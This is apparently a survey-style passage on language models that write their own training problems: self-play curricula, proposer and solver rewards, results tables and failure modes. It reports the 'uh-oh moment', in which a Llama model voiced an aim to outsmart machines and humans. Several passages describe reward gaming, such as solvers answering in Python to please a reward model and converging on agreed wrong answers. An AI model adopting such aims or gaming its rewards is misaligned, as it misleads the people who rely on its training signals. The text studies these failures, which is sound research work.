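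The DiCode system picks a level that the agent solves at least half of the time. If the level already has variants, the agent must also fail most of the time on those. A language model receives a description of this level and the agent's success rates at various skills. It describes a new level in words and then writes the code. The code can set up the terrain, give the agent equipment, change how much damage enemies do and define a goal. The system runs each program briefly and discards those that crash. The agent trains on a mixture of new levels, old levels and the real game, which always gets 20% of the simulation steps.

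Early levels gave the agent generous supplies and ready-made workstations. Later levels removed these and added enemies. The average success rate across the training levels stayed at around 0.5. Mitsides and colleagues had to add a large bonus for completing each level's goal. Without it, the agent collected the game's easy rewards and ignored the goal, so the language model couldn't use the success rates to distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the agent wasn't attempting.

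After two billion steps, DiCode agents had an average return of 48.55 on unseen worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, which was ordinary training on random worlds with no curriculum. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%, and defeated a late-game enemy called a gnome warrior in 15%, which none of the other agents did. Replay and Sampling For Learnability did no better than ordinary training, probably because they could choose only among terrain layouts, while the game is hard because it requires a long chain of skills.

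| Version of DiCode | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Starting level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language models | 45.88 and 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goals | 42.82 |
| No information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.12 |

The fixed task suites left open whether adaptive curricula help because their tasks are new or because the difficulty matches the agent. The version in the last row kept supplying new environments, but its language model had no information about how the agent was doing, and the advantage over ordinary training disappeared. New tasks alone were therefore not enough here, although this version also lost the ability to build on earlier levels, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

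DiCode agents learned to equip themselves before going deeper, which helps them only much later. They may have planned this, or they may have learned a rule such as "make armour before taking the stairs". The experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that DiCode inherits the coin-guessing problem because it uses the learnability score. They think its concrete goals give some protection, since success depends mostly on skill, and they suggest adding a measure of learning progress. This much larger space of tasks is also still limited to what the game's engine can simulate. The language model can rearrange the world and alter the rules of combat, but it can't add mechanics that the engine lacks.

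## Language models that write their own training problems

The language model in DiCode writes levels for a separate agent, but other researchers train a language model on problems it writes itself. In one role, the proposer, the model writes a problem. A checker, such as a program interpreter, rejects invalid problems and, where it can, works out the right answer. In the other role, the solver, the model attempts the problem several times. The solver gets a reward for each correct attempt, and the share of correct attempts determines the proposer's reward. Training then updates both roles, which may be two networks or a single network with two prompts. Since the proposer's reward depends on the solver's current success rate, the problems should get harder as the solver improves.

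### Alice and Bob

The idea is older than its use in language models. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) gave an agent in a simulated world two policies, called Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing it, for example by walking to a switch and turning off the light. Bob then has to undo what Alice did or, if the world is reset, repeat it. In the reset version, every task is possible because Alice has just done it.

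If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_B = −γ t_B and R_A = γ max(0, t_B − t_A),

where γ is a scaling constant. When Bob fails, t_B counts as the time that Alice left over. Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps. A task that takes Alice 5 steps and defeats Bob pays Alice 25 − 5 = 20 (times γ), while one that takes Alice 10 steps pays only 20 − 10 = 10. Alice therefore does best with the shortest tasks that Bob can't yet do, and these are probably within Bob's reach soon.

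Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argued that in a finite, deterministic world, with policies simple enough to write out as tables, Bob eventually learns to get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. If Bob were slow at some task, Alice could gain reward by setting it, and Bob could then gain reward by getting faster. This continues until Bob is as fast as possible at every task. Alice then earns nothing from any task and Bob has nothing left to learn, so how much he learns depends on how much there is to do in the world.

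### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied the idea to language models, with a Python interpreter as the world. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply whichever part is missing:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that fits.
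- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

For the first two types, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to find the output. For induction, the proposer writes new inputs for an existing program. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or give different outputs on two runs. Python also checks the answers. In abduction, any input that produces the right output is correct, and in induction, the solver's program must work on examples the solver hasn't seen. One network is both proposer and solver. The researchers supplied a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. Their "zero data" claim covers only this stage of training, since the network had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

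The solver tries each problem eight times. If a share p̂ of the attempts succeeds, the proposer's reward is

1 − p̂ if 0 < p̂ < 1, and 0 if p̂ = 0 or p̂ = 1.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts. Aiming for that difficulty is risky, because the solver often fails all eight attempts at such a problem and the proposer then gets no reward. If the solver's true success rate is p, the proposer's expected reward is (1−p) − (1−p)⁸, which peaks at p ≈ 0.26. The reward therefore favours harder problems than the learnability score, which peaks at p = 0.5. *More* (October 2026) still uses the same rule to reward its proposer.

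The table shows average scores on standard code and mathematics tests before and after training.

| Starting model | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The gains in mathematics are striking because all the training problems were about code. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model averaged 50.4 over mathematics and code, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems. In mathematics alone, three of those comparable models did better, scoring between 41.6 and 45.8. Some of the improvement may come from drawing out abilities the starting models already had. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 37.0 in mathematics, close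 to the 38.4 that Absolute Zero reached from the base version.

Zhao and colleagues tested how much it mattered that the proposer learned to set suitable problems by removing parts of the method one at a time. They used the plain 7B model, whose overall average had risen from 39.8 to 46.8.

| Version | Overall average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 46.8 |
| Proposer writes problems but gets no training | 45.4 |
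| Proposer sees no earlier problems | 43.8 |
| No induction problems | 43.8 |
| Deduction problems only | 43.3 |

Training the proposer accounts for only 1.4 of the 7 points. Variety seems to matter more. The proposer is given earlier problems so that it can write different ones, and removing them lowered the score by 3 points. The untrained proposer shared its weights with the improving solver, so its problems may have become harder anyway. Still, these results only weakly support the idea that such training works because it matches difficulty to the solver.

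Some of the solver's written reasoning looks like search. In one abduction problem, it proposed an input, traced the program by hand, found that the output was wrong and tried several more inputs until one gave the right output. This involves comparing the consequences of different choices, at least in the written reasoning. In induction problems, the trained models often interspersed their code with comments that read like step-by-step plans. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the code depended on those comments.

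### The "uh-oh moment"

During training, the Llama model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment". They reported that the model occasionally produced such worrying reasoning, and they called for research on safety-aware training.

On its own, the trace is weak evidence that the training created a dangerous goal. The proposer's job is to write puzzles that a solver usually gets wrong, and a sentence about outsmarting machines could be an exaggerated description of that job. Language models also pick up such language from their pretraining text. To show that the training loop was responsible, researchers would need to count such passages before and after training and compare the counts with those from a Llama model trained on human-written problems. They would also need to check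 whether the model acts differently when it writes them.

The trace does reveal a gap in the method. Absolute Zero's rewards depend on whether the code runs, whether the answer is right and whether the response has the required format, so they don't discourage alarming reasoning that leads to a good puzzle or a correct answer.

### R-Zero

Most questions don't come with an interpreter that can compute the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore let the solver vote. It answers each mathematics question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If p̂ is the share of answers that agree with the majority, the proposer's reward is

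1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for writing many similarly worded questions in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight do and 0 when all ten do.

The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model but train separately, in turns. After a brief period of training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven answers agreed, and the solver trains on them with the majority answer as the target. The process then repeats.

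Agreement between the solver's answers is a poor measure of whether they are correct. If five of the ten answers contain the same mistake, the proposer gets the full reward, and training pushes the solver towards the mistake. Huang and colleagues compared samples of the majority answers with those of GPT-4o, a stronger model. The share that matched fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In another check, with Google's Gemini as the judge, it fell from 71% to 49%. This was partly because the questions got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of those from the third.

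The solver improved despite the bad labels. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score had risen from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics tests and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three general reasoning tests. These figures come from the results tables, which show gains of 7.4 and 4.8 points, whereas the abstract gives 6.5 and 7.5. The same model averaged 50.6 in mathematics when trained on human-labelled problems, so the self-written questions were almost as useful. With more rounds, however, the scores fell.

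Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained proposer. These questions alone accounted for 2.4 of the 7.4 points the 4B model gained in its mathematics average. For the 8B model, they accounted for 3.5 of the 5.1 points gained in mathematics but none of the gain in general reasoning, where only the trained proposer's questions helped. This is better evidence for adapting the questions than Absolute Zero provides, though the benefit varies a lot between models and tests.

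### Paying the proposer for the solver's failures

*Search Self-play* (2025), which trains models to answer questions with a search tool, gives the proposer a simpler reward of 1 − p̂, which rises whenever the solver does worse. This formula is the same as Absolute Zero's except for problems the solver never gets right. Each response is checked against a known answer.

| Observed success rate p̂ | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty | *Search Self-play* |
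|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in the top row matters because a proposer that is rewarded whenever the solver fails gets the most reward by posing impossible problems, like the maze generator that walls off the goal.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) faced a version of this problem in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, where the tasks are ordinary instructions, such as requests to explain something or write a plan. A code interpreter can't check the solver's answers, so a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores them. The proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score. One network plays both roles, and a penalty for straying from the original model discourages the proposer from writing meaningless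 text.

The instructions did become more demanding. One example after 500 rounds of training was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. An example after 1,000 rounds was to design a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank, and one after 1,500 was to create a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The later tasks are harder but also close to impossible, and the solver's replies to them mostly just looked like solutions.

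In some runs, training degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful, because this scored well. To fix this, the researchers had the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 for clarity and usefulness, and added the rating to both roles' rewards. The proposer then does best with clear instructions that have useful answers but still get low scores from the reward model. Kuba and colleagues report that this change let them continue training more or less indefinitely.

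GPT-4o compared answers from trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the original model's answers. Because ties are possible, the original would win only about a third of comparisons against itself. The model trained by self-play won 40.6%, compared with 40.9% for one trained on existing instructions. Applying self-play to the second model raised its win rate to 43.1% with the quality rating, but lowered it to 40.0% without the rating. The overall gain is small and uneven. The win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% on one set of conversational prompts, but fell on a set of typical chatbot requests.

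### AlphaProof's variants of a hard problem

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024 and described in *Nature* in 2025, starts from a problem that people want solved. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with search. It first trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

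AlphaProof may fail every attempt at a very hard problem, which leaves it with no learning signal. A language model then writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases, simplified versions and generalisations. AlphaProof can prove some of these straight away. Training on those proofs helps it prove related variants that it couldn't prove before, and eventually perhaps the original problem. A badly chosen variant wastes computation, but AlphaProof can't learn a false proof from it, because Lean would reject the proof.

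At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, using days of computation. This is strong evidence that self-written problems can help a system find solutions it could not find before. But these problems are all variants of a single target problem, so this stage of training specializes the network in that problem.

### Pretraining without natural data

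The methods described so far start with a network that has already learned a great deal from people. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) starts with two untrained networks. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a language with eight basic instructions and a few shortcuts. The language is universal, which means that any possible computation can be written as a program in it. A computer runs each program, and the other network, the learner, practises predicting the resulting bytes one at a time. The learner trains as language models normally do in pretraining, so only the generator uses reinforcement learning.

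Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner predicts badly. This fails because random bytes are always hard to predict and contain nothing to learn, just like the coin toss that defeats the learnability score. They chose a measure of learning progress instead, after trying several on a small scale:

r = |g · P(θ_half − θ_now)|.

Here g is the gradient of the learner's prediction error on the new sequence, which describes how that error changes with each of the learner's weights. θ_now and θ_half are the learner's weights now and halfway through the training so far, and P rescales the differences as the training algorithm does. The gradient is close to zero for a sequence the learner has mastered. Noise produces a large gradient, but it should point in directions unrelated to what the learner has been learning. A high reward requires a sequence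 that the learner still predicts badly and that builds on its recent progress.

The researchers then tested the learner on web text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code, without training it on any of them. Its predictions improved steadily as self-play used more computation. On web text, the fitted curve implies that ten times as much computation removes about 25% of the error that further training could remove. Published curves for models trained directly on text imply 10–20%. On computer code, the figure is about 23% for self-play and 32% for direct training. These figures measure how fast the models improve, not how good they are. A model that has never seen text can't have learned facts about the world, so its error levels off at a higher value than that of a model trained on text.

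Cowsik and colleagues found that progress was much slower when they trained on programs drawn at random from the same language. Among 164 million random programs, the only recognisable mathematical sequences were arithmetic ones such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The trained generator found geometric sequences within 256 rounds and the Fibonacci numbers within 512. A fixed, hand-designed source of data based on artificial grammars did better than self-play on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech.

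The comparison with random programs is unusually well controlled, because both methods could draw on the same programs. But it doesn't show that the programs have to match the learner's current level. In another experiment, the researchers collected programs from 16 stages of the generator's training and gave fixed collections of them to new learners. Collections that included later stages produced better learners. So at least part of the benefit comes from finding programs with useful structure, and a fixed dataset can contain those too.

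The experiment has other limits. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the researchers used some real text and DNA to choose training settings, though not to train the networks. Starting ordinary pretraining from the self-play learner reduced the amount of real data needed, for example from 496 million to 320 million tokens of audio, but the difference in final performance was much smaller. What the learner picks up might be useful in a world model, but the experiment is not evidence of planning, because the learner only predicts and never has to choose an action.

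### Is this self-play?

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-play as training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. All the methods in which a model writes its own problems fit this definition, but most differ from self-play in Go, where both players have the same job, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the rules determine who won.

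Absolute Zero's rewards are almost strictly competitive. Apart from penalties for wrong or badly formatted responses, the proposer's reward and the solver's average reward sum to 1 whenever at least one attempt succeeds. When every attempt fails, both get nothing, so they share an interest in avoiding impossible problems. In R-Zero, both gain from more agreement until half of the answers agree, and their interests conflict only above that point. When Bob finishes a task more slowly than Alice did, each extra step by Bob moves reward from Bob to Alice, but each extra step by Alice lowers Alice's reward without raising Bob's. The rewards in Search Self-play and the original version of Language Self-Play are strictly competitive, but Kuba and colleagues gave up that property in Language Self-Play to keep the training useful.

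How the difficulty changes during training matters more than whether the method is called self-play. When two equal copies of an agent play Go, each wins half of the decisive games, whatever their level. Nothing similar fixes a solver's success rate when a proposer writes its problems. The rate stays in the useful range only if the proposer keeps finding new problems that are hard, solvable and possible to check. If the proposer can't, the solver succeeds on everything and reward saturates, as it would on a fixed task suite. Language models can also play competitive games against themselves, as in SPIRAL, which removes the dependence on a proposer but ties the training to those games.

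### What the laboratories have published

Language Self-Play came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, R-Zero partly from Tencent, and AlphaProof from Google DeepMind. Meta's and Tencent's papers report experiments on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and neither describes using its method to train the company's leading models. AlphaProof is a full-scale system, but it was built for formal mathematics.

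Chen, Wang and Qu caution that outsiders can see only what leading laboratories choose to publish about their work. They discuss an Anthropic essay on recursive self-improvement, which reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. That figure measures AI's engineering work, and it doesn't show how many of Claude's training problems a model wrote or whether their difficulty adapted to Claude's abilities.

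## Why self-written problems stop helping

R-Zero's scores rose for three rounds and then fell. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the method for 15 rounds to follow the decline. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 500 held-out mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Round | Accuracy on a single attempt | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
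|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

R-Zero trains only on questions that the solver answers inconsistently, so the solver still had differences in reward to learn from. The variance of the rewards fluctuated during the run but did not predict the later fall in accuracy.

Self-written problems can stop helping because the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds at a new problem, not on whether practising it helps with any other. The proposer can keep its reward high, and the solver's learning signal strong, by writing problems that teach nothing useful.

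Competition between copies of a language model can fail in a similar way. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trained a model by self-play in a negotiation game. The training reward grew normally, but the model's win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, collapsed.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, made usefulness measurable by fixing a list of problems they wanted solved. The list contains 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate mathematics, written in Lean, the proof-checking language that AlphaProof uses. The researchers had removed theorems that were easy for existing provers or appeared to be false.

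Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs. One copy is the solver and another is the proposer. The third, called the guide, judges the proposer's problems. Each round has four steps:

1. For each target theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes one simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs.
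3. The guide scores the new theorems.
4. Training updates the solver on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems that it proved in more than half of its attempts. It also updates the proposer, but not the guide.

The proposer's reward is the product of two terms, R_solve and R_guide. If the solver proves a share s of its attempts, R_solve is 1 − s. It drops to 0 if every attempt fails, or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch. The guide rates a theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and the redundancy of its premises as 0 or 1. Then

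R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it 0. Suppose the solver proves a theorem twice in eight attempts, and the guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before the training algorithm rescales it within the batch. With a tangled conclusion, the same theorem would earn nothing, however well its difficulty suited the solver.

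The guide's standards came partly from people. Bailey and colleagues watched a long test run, noted what was wrong with the problems, and rewrote the guide's instructions so that it scored problems with those faults lower.

They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets, using the best of three training objectives they had tried. To estimate where each method would end up, they fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once:

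R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the number of outputs the model has generated, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the value of C at which the curve is halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling for Self-Guided Self-Play was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning, and Self-Guided Self-Play passed ordinary training's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. Ordinary training had left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million outputs. Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost 10% of these, though it took 8 million outputs.

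After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven, because the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes. The result shows how much long training can achieve with a small model on a fixed list of targets, but it doesn't show that the small model is the better prover.

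The fitted ceiling is 67.1%, which leaves about a third of the targets unproved. Some of those may be false, since a program translated them into Lean and the filters can't have caught every mistake. The formula also levels off by design, so it can estimate a limit but can't show that one exists.

### Removing one part at a time

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer eventually wrote far more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer targets. Over 80% of the new theorems had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the usual length. The proposer was probably rewarded for this because "A or B or C" is true whenever one of its parts is, so adding parts makes a theorem harder to read without making it unprovable.

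The fitted ceiling fell by only 1.6 points, from 67.1% to 65.5%, and ceilings from repeated fits to parts of the same data varied by about 1.1 points. Even without the guide, the method did much better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more. Another version gave the proposer no targets or guide, only a request for an interesting theorem and a reward for difficulty. It wrote many theorems that were hard but provable, yet the solver did no better on the targets than it did without self-written problems. This is the study's clearest evidence that problems can have the right difficulty and still not help the solver.

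A frozen proposer can't learn to write contrived problems, but it also can't adapt as the solver improves. The solver soon mastered most of the proposer's problems, leaving fewer to learn from, and the method turned back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The final result was better than with ordinary training but worse than with a proposer that learned without a guide. AlphaProof also used a fixed model to write its variants. Such a model is in effect a very large fixed task suite, so AlphaProof may face the same limit in a long enough run.

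In the last experiment, Bailey and colleagues switched the solver's training to CISPO, which compares attempts within a group much as GRPO does. The solver's eight attempts at a theorem became nearly identical. Success rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, so the proposer stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. The solver's attempts therefore have to vary somewhat for the proposer to have any signal to learn from.

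*Question Begets Question* (2026) gives further evidence that harder problems aren't always better. It built three curricula over 20 rounds of training on competition mathematics, each by generating new problems from a different starting set. When the model could solve the starting problems in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, it kept improving to the end. With starting problems it solved 1 to 7 times, its performance peaked midway and then declined, and with a mixture of the two it plateaued early. Many proposers' rewards, including the 1 − s in Self-Guided Self-Play, favour the harder problems.

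A more direct approach is to reward the proposer for how its problems affect the solver. *CompassPlay* (2026) tries this on the same 3,323 theorems. The proposer's reward is high when training on a new problem would change the solver's weights in much the same direction as training on a known proof of a related target.

### Checking what enters training

Lean rejects false proofs, so a bad problem in Self-Guided Self-Play wastes effort but doesn't teach the solver anything untrue. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of weaker checks in *Survive or Collapse*. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote short Python programs with inputs and then predicted their outputs, as in Absolute Zero's deduction problems.

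Pu and colleagues separated the gate, which decides what problems enter the training pool, from the rewards. When the gate is on, a program enters only if it runs and gives the same output twice, and when it is off, any readable proposal enters. The solver gets either a "grounded" reward, which compares its answer with the program's real output, or an agreement reward, which is the share of 16 answers that match. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer claimed.

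They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations. Its programs always return a single integer, so ambiguous outputs can't occur.

| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
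| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, under every reward, the model learned when the gate was on and its accuracy fell to almost zero when the gate was off.

The failures had two causes. A solver rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, its reward was near the maximum and its accuracy near zero. A solver rewarded for correct outputs failed because the pool filled with programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimals or other side effects, so no answer was reliably correct. Such programs can't be written in the small language, where solvers with grounded rewards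 stayed near their starting level.

Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". In Python, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed faster when the proposer used real outputs than when it used its own claims, though both versions ended near zero. According to them, access to the truth led the proposer to write cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle into a shared wrong answer. In the small language, the solver ended with higher accuracy when the proposer used real outputs (0.38 against 0.18), so a truthful proposer may not always make things worse.

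The gate had to be strict. Pu and colleagues let a fraction of the failing programs through while rewarding the solver for agreement. When 5% got through, accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but only 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other coding tasks was still slightly above its starting level at 40%, so a team watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

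A strict gate keeps training stable but doesn't prevent a plateau. The model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as it replayed old problems, and stopped improving at step 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified for training. Loosening the gate after 150 steps made the results worse.

### When the majority is wrong

Even when a gate has established that a problem has a definite answer, a majority vote like R-Zero's may pick the wrong one. Training on that answer makes it more common, so it wins the next vote more easily. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. Raising the difficulty in an adaptive curriculum therefore also makes the labels less reliable.

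*Tempo-Zero* (2026) measured the problem in questions about video, using program-generated scenes so that the true answers were known. A vote would have chosen the wrong label for 52.5% of 7,420 groups of answers. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight answers were identical and wrong, so discarding questions with low agreement wouldn't have removed these errors. With labels from the programs instead, an 8-billion-parameter solver improved from 25.9% to 42.8% on held-out questions. This remedy requires a program that can supply the answer.

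### Different words, same problem

Even correct and well-posed problems lose their value if they are all alike. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, sorted mathematics problems into 128 groups by meaning, using a network that places similar texts close together. Questions from an untrained 4-billion-parameter proposer fell into 89 of the groups. After four rounds of R-Zero, the proposer's questions fell into only 65, and one group held 951 questions, nearly all asking for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another.

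R-Zero penalises repetition, but the penalty only compares the wording of questions within a single batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the proposer can still repeat questions from earlier rounds, or write differently worded questions that require the same reasoning.

Mishra's remedy, Prism, gives the proposer a bonus for questions in groups it has rarely visited. The bonus multiplies the reward for suitable difficulty, so an impossible question in a rare group still gets no reward. The number of groups in use rose to 107. Accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose from 79.6% under R-Zero to 81.0%, a gain of about seven problems, and accuracy rose from 57.3% to 61.3% on the AMC competition.

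These gains are modest and depend on the size of the bonus. Two of the three other sizes Mishra tried gave scores below R-Zero's on MATH. Mishra also used the same network to define the groups, award the bonus and measure the variety, so the increase from 65 to 107 groups may overstate how much the mathematics broadened.

### How much is left to learn

Several researchers have looked for a measure that would notice a useless curriculum before test scores fall. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that each round's data must contain more structure that the model can learn. To define this, they consider all models P within a given budget of size and computation, and choose the one that minimises

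|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the model's description, and the second is how badly the model predicts the data X. For the best P, the first term measures the learnable information and the second measures what looks like noise. A million zeros contain almost no learnable information or noise, while a million coin tosses are nearly all noise. Records of chess games contain much more to learn, because predicting the moves depends on many regularities. The split depends on the learner, so data that looks like noise to a small model may have a lot of structure for a larger one.

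Self-written problems can get harder without teaching the solver more. A proposer can add steps or clutter to the same kind of problem, or produce problems that look random to the solver. Liu and colleagues estimated the learnable information in data from self-play like Absolute Zero's and found that it fluctuated widely between rounds instead of rising steadily. They propose updating the proposer and the checker as the solver improves, enlarging the model, and having it seek outside information, but they didn't test the three together. They acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable structure may not be useful for any task.

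Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure with a similar name. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then check how much worse it predicts the next round's data:

C_t = (average prediction error on round t) − (average prediction error on round t−1),

where both errors come from the model trained on round t−1. If C_t is close to zero, the new data mostly repeats the old. In the long R-Zero run it reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six methods, it fell below a warning threshold one to four rounds before the peak.

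Random text is also hard to predict and would give a high C_t, so the measure can test for repetition but not for usefulness.

The six methods averaged 46.3% accuracy when training stopped after two rounds below the threshold, compared with 39.0% when it ran to the end. But stopping only preserves what the model has already learned. To improve it further, Wang and colleagues added outside problems similar to those the model got wrong, which raised its mathematics average by another 2.1 points.

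### What the proposer knows

A proposer that draws only on its own weights will eventually run short of new kinds of problems, and this may happen sooner in small models. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools, such as a flight search. For each problem, a generator wrote a user request, a list of available tools and the correct call. It earned the full difficulty reward when the solver succeeded in 25–75% of its attempts.

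After three rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five benchmarks had risen from 24.9 to 47.8. Freezing the generator lowered the score by 6.2 points, which is consistent with Bailey's result. Using one network for both roles lowered it by 17.4 points, although Absolute Zero trains a single network without this problem.

When Acikgoz and colleagues continued to five rounds, the smaller models peaked at around the third and then levelled off or declined slightly, while a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end. They suggest that larger models reach their limit later, which is plausible, but five rounds is a short test. The larger model had also gained only 4.5 points after three rounds, reaching 48.5, so the two models had almost the same score at that point.

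In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated the effective number of distinct kinds. Without examples to start from, the most varied model scored 12.0. With prompts that drew on a whole collection of 175 human-written tasks, the score reached 29.1, higher than the collection's own score of 20.0. Outside examples can therefore lead a proposer to write requests that are more varied than the examples themselves, though the experiment didn't train a solver on those requests.

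### Five ways to stall

The failures fall into five groups, and each has at least a partial remedy.

| Failure | Remedy tested | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty without usefulness | Bailey and colleagues tied problems to unsolved targets and had a guide score them | 7B model, 200 rounds | Higher ceiling, but about a third of targets remain unproved |
| Wrong answers rewarded | Pu and colleagues ran each program before admitting it | 4B model, up to 700 training steps | Prevented collapse, but learning still stopped |
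| Loss of variety in problems | Mishra rewarded rarely visited topics | 4B model, four rounds | Broader topics and small gains |
| Loss of variety in answers | Bailey and colleagues changed the solver's training objective | 7B model, 200 rounds | The proposer kept learning |
| Proposer limited by what the model knows | Wang and colleagues added outside problems | 4B model, one added stage | 2.1 points, with no test of whether gains continue |

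None of these experiments trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Much larger models may stall later or in different ways.

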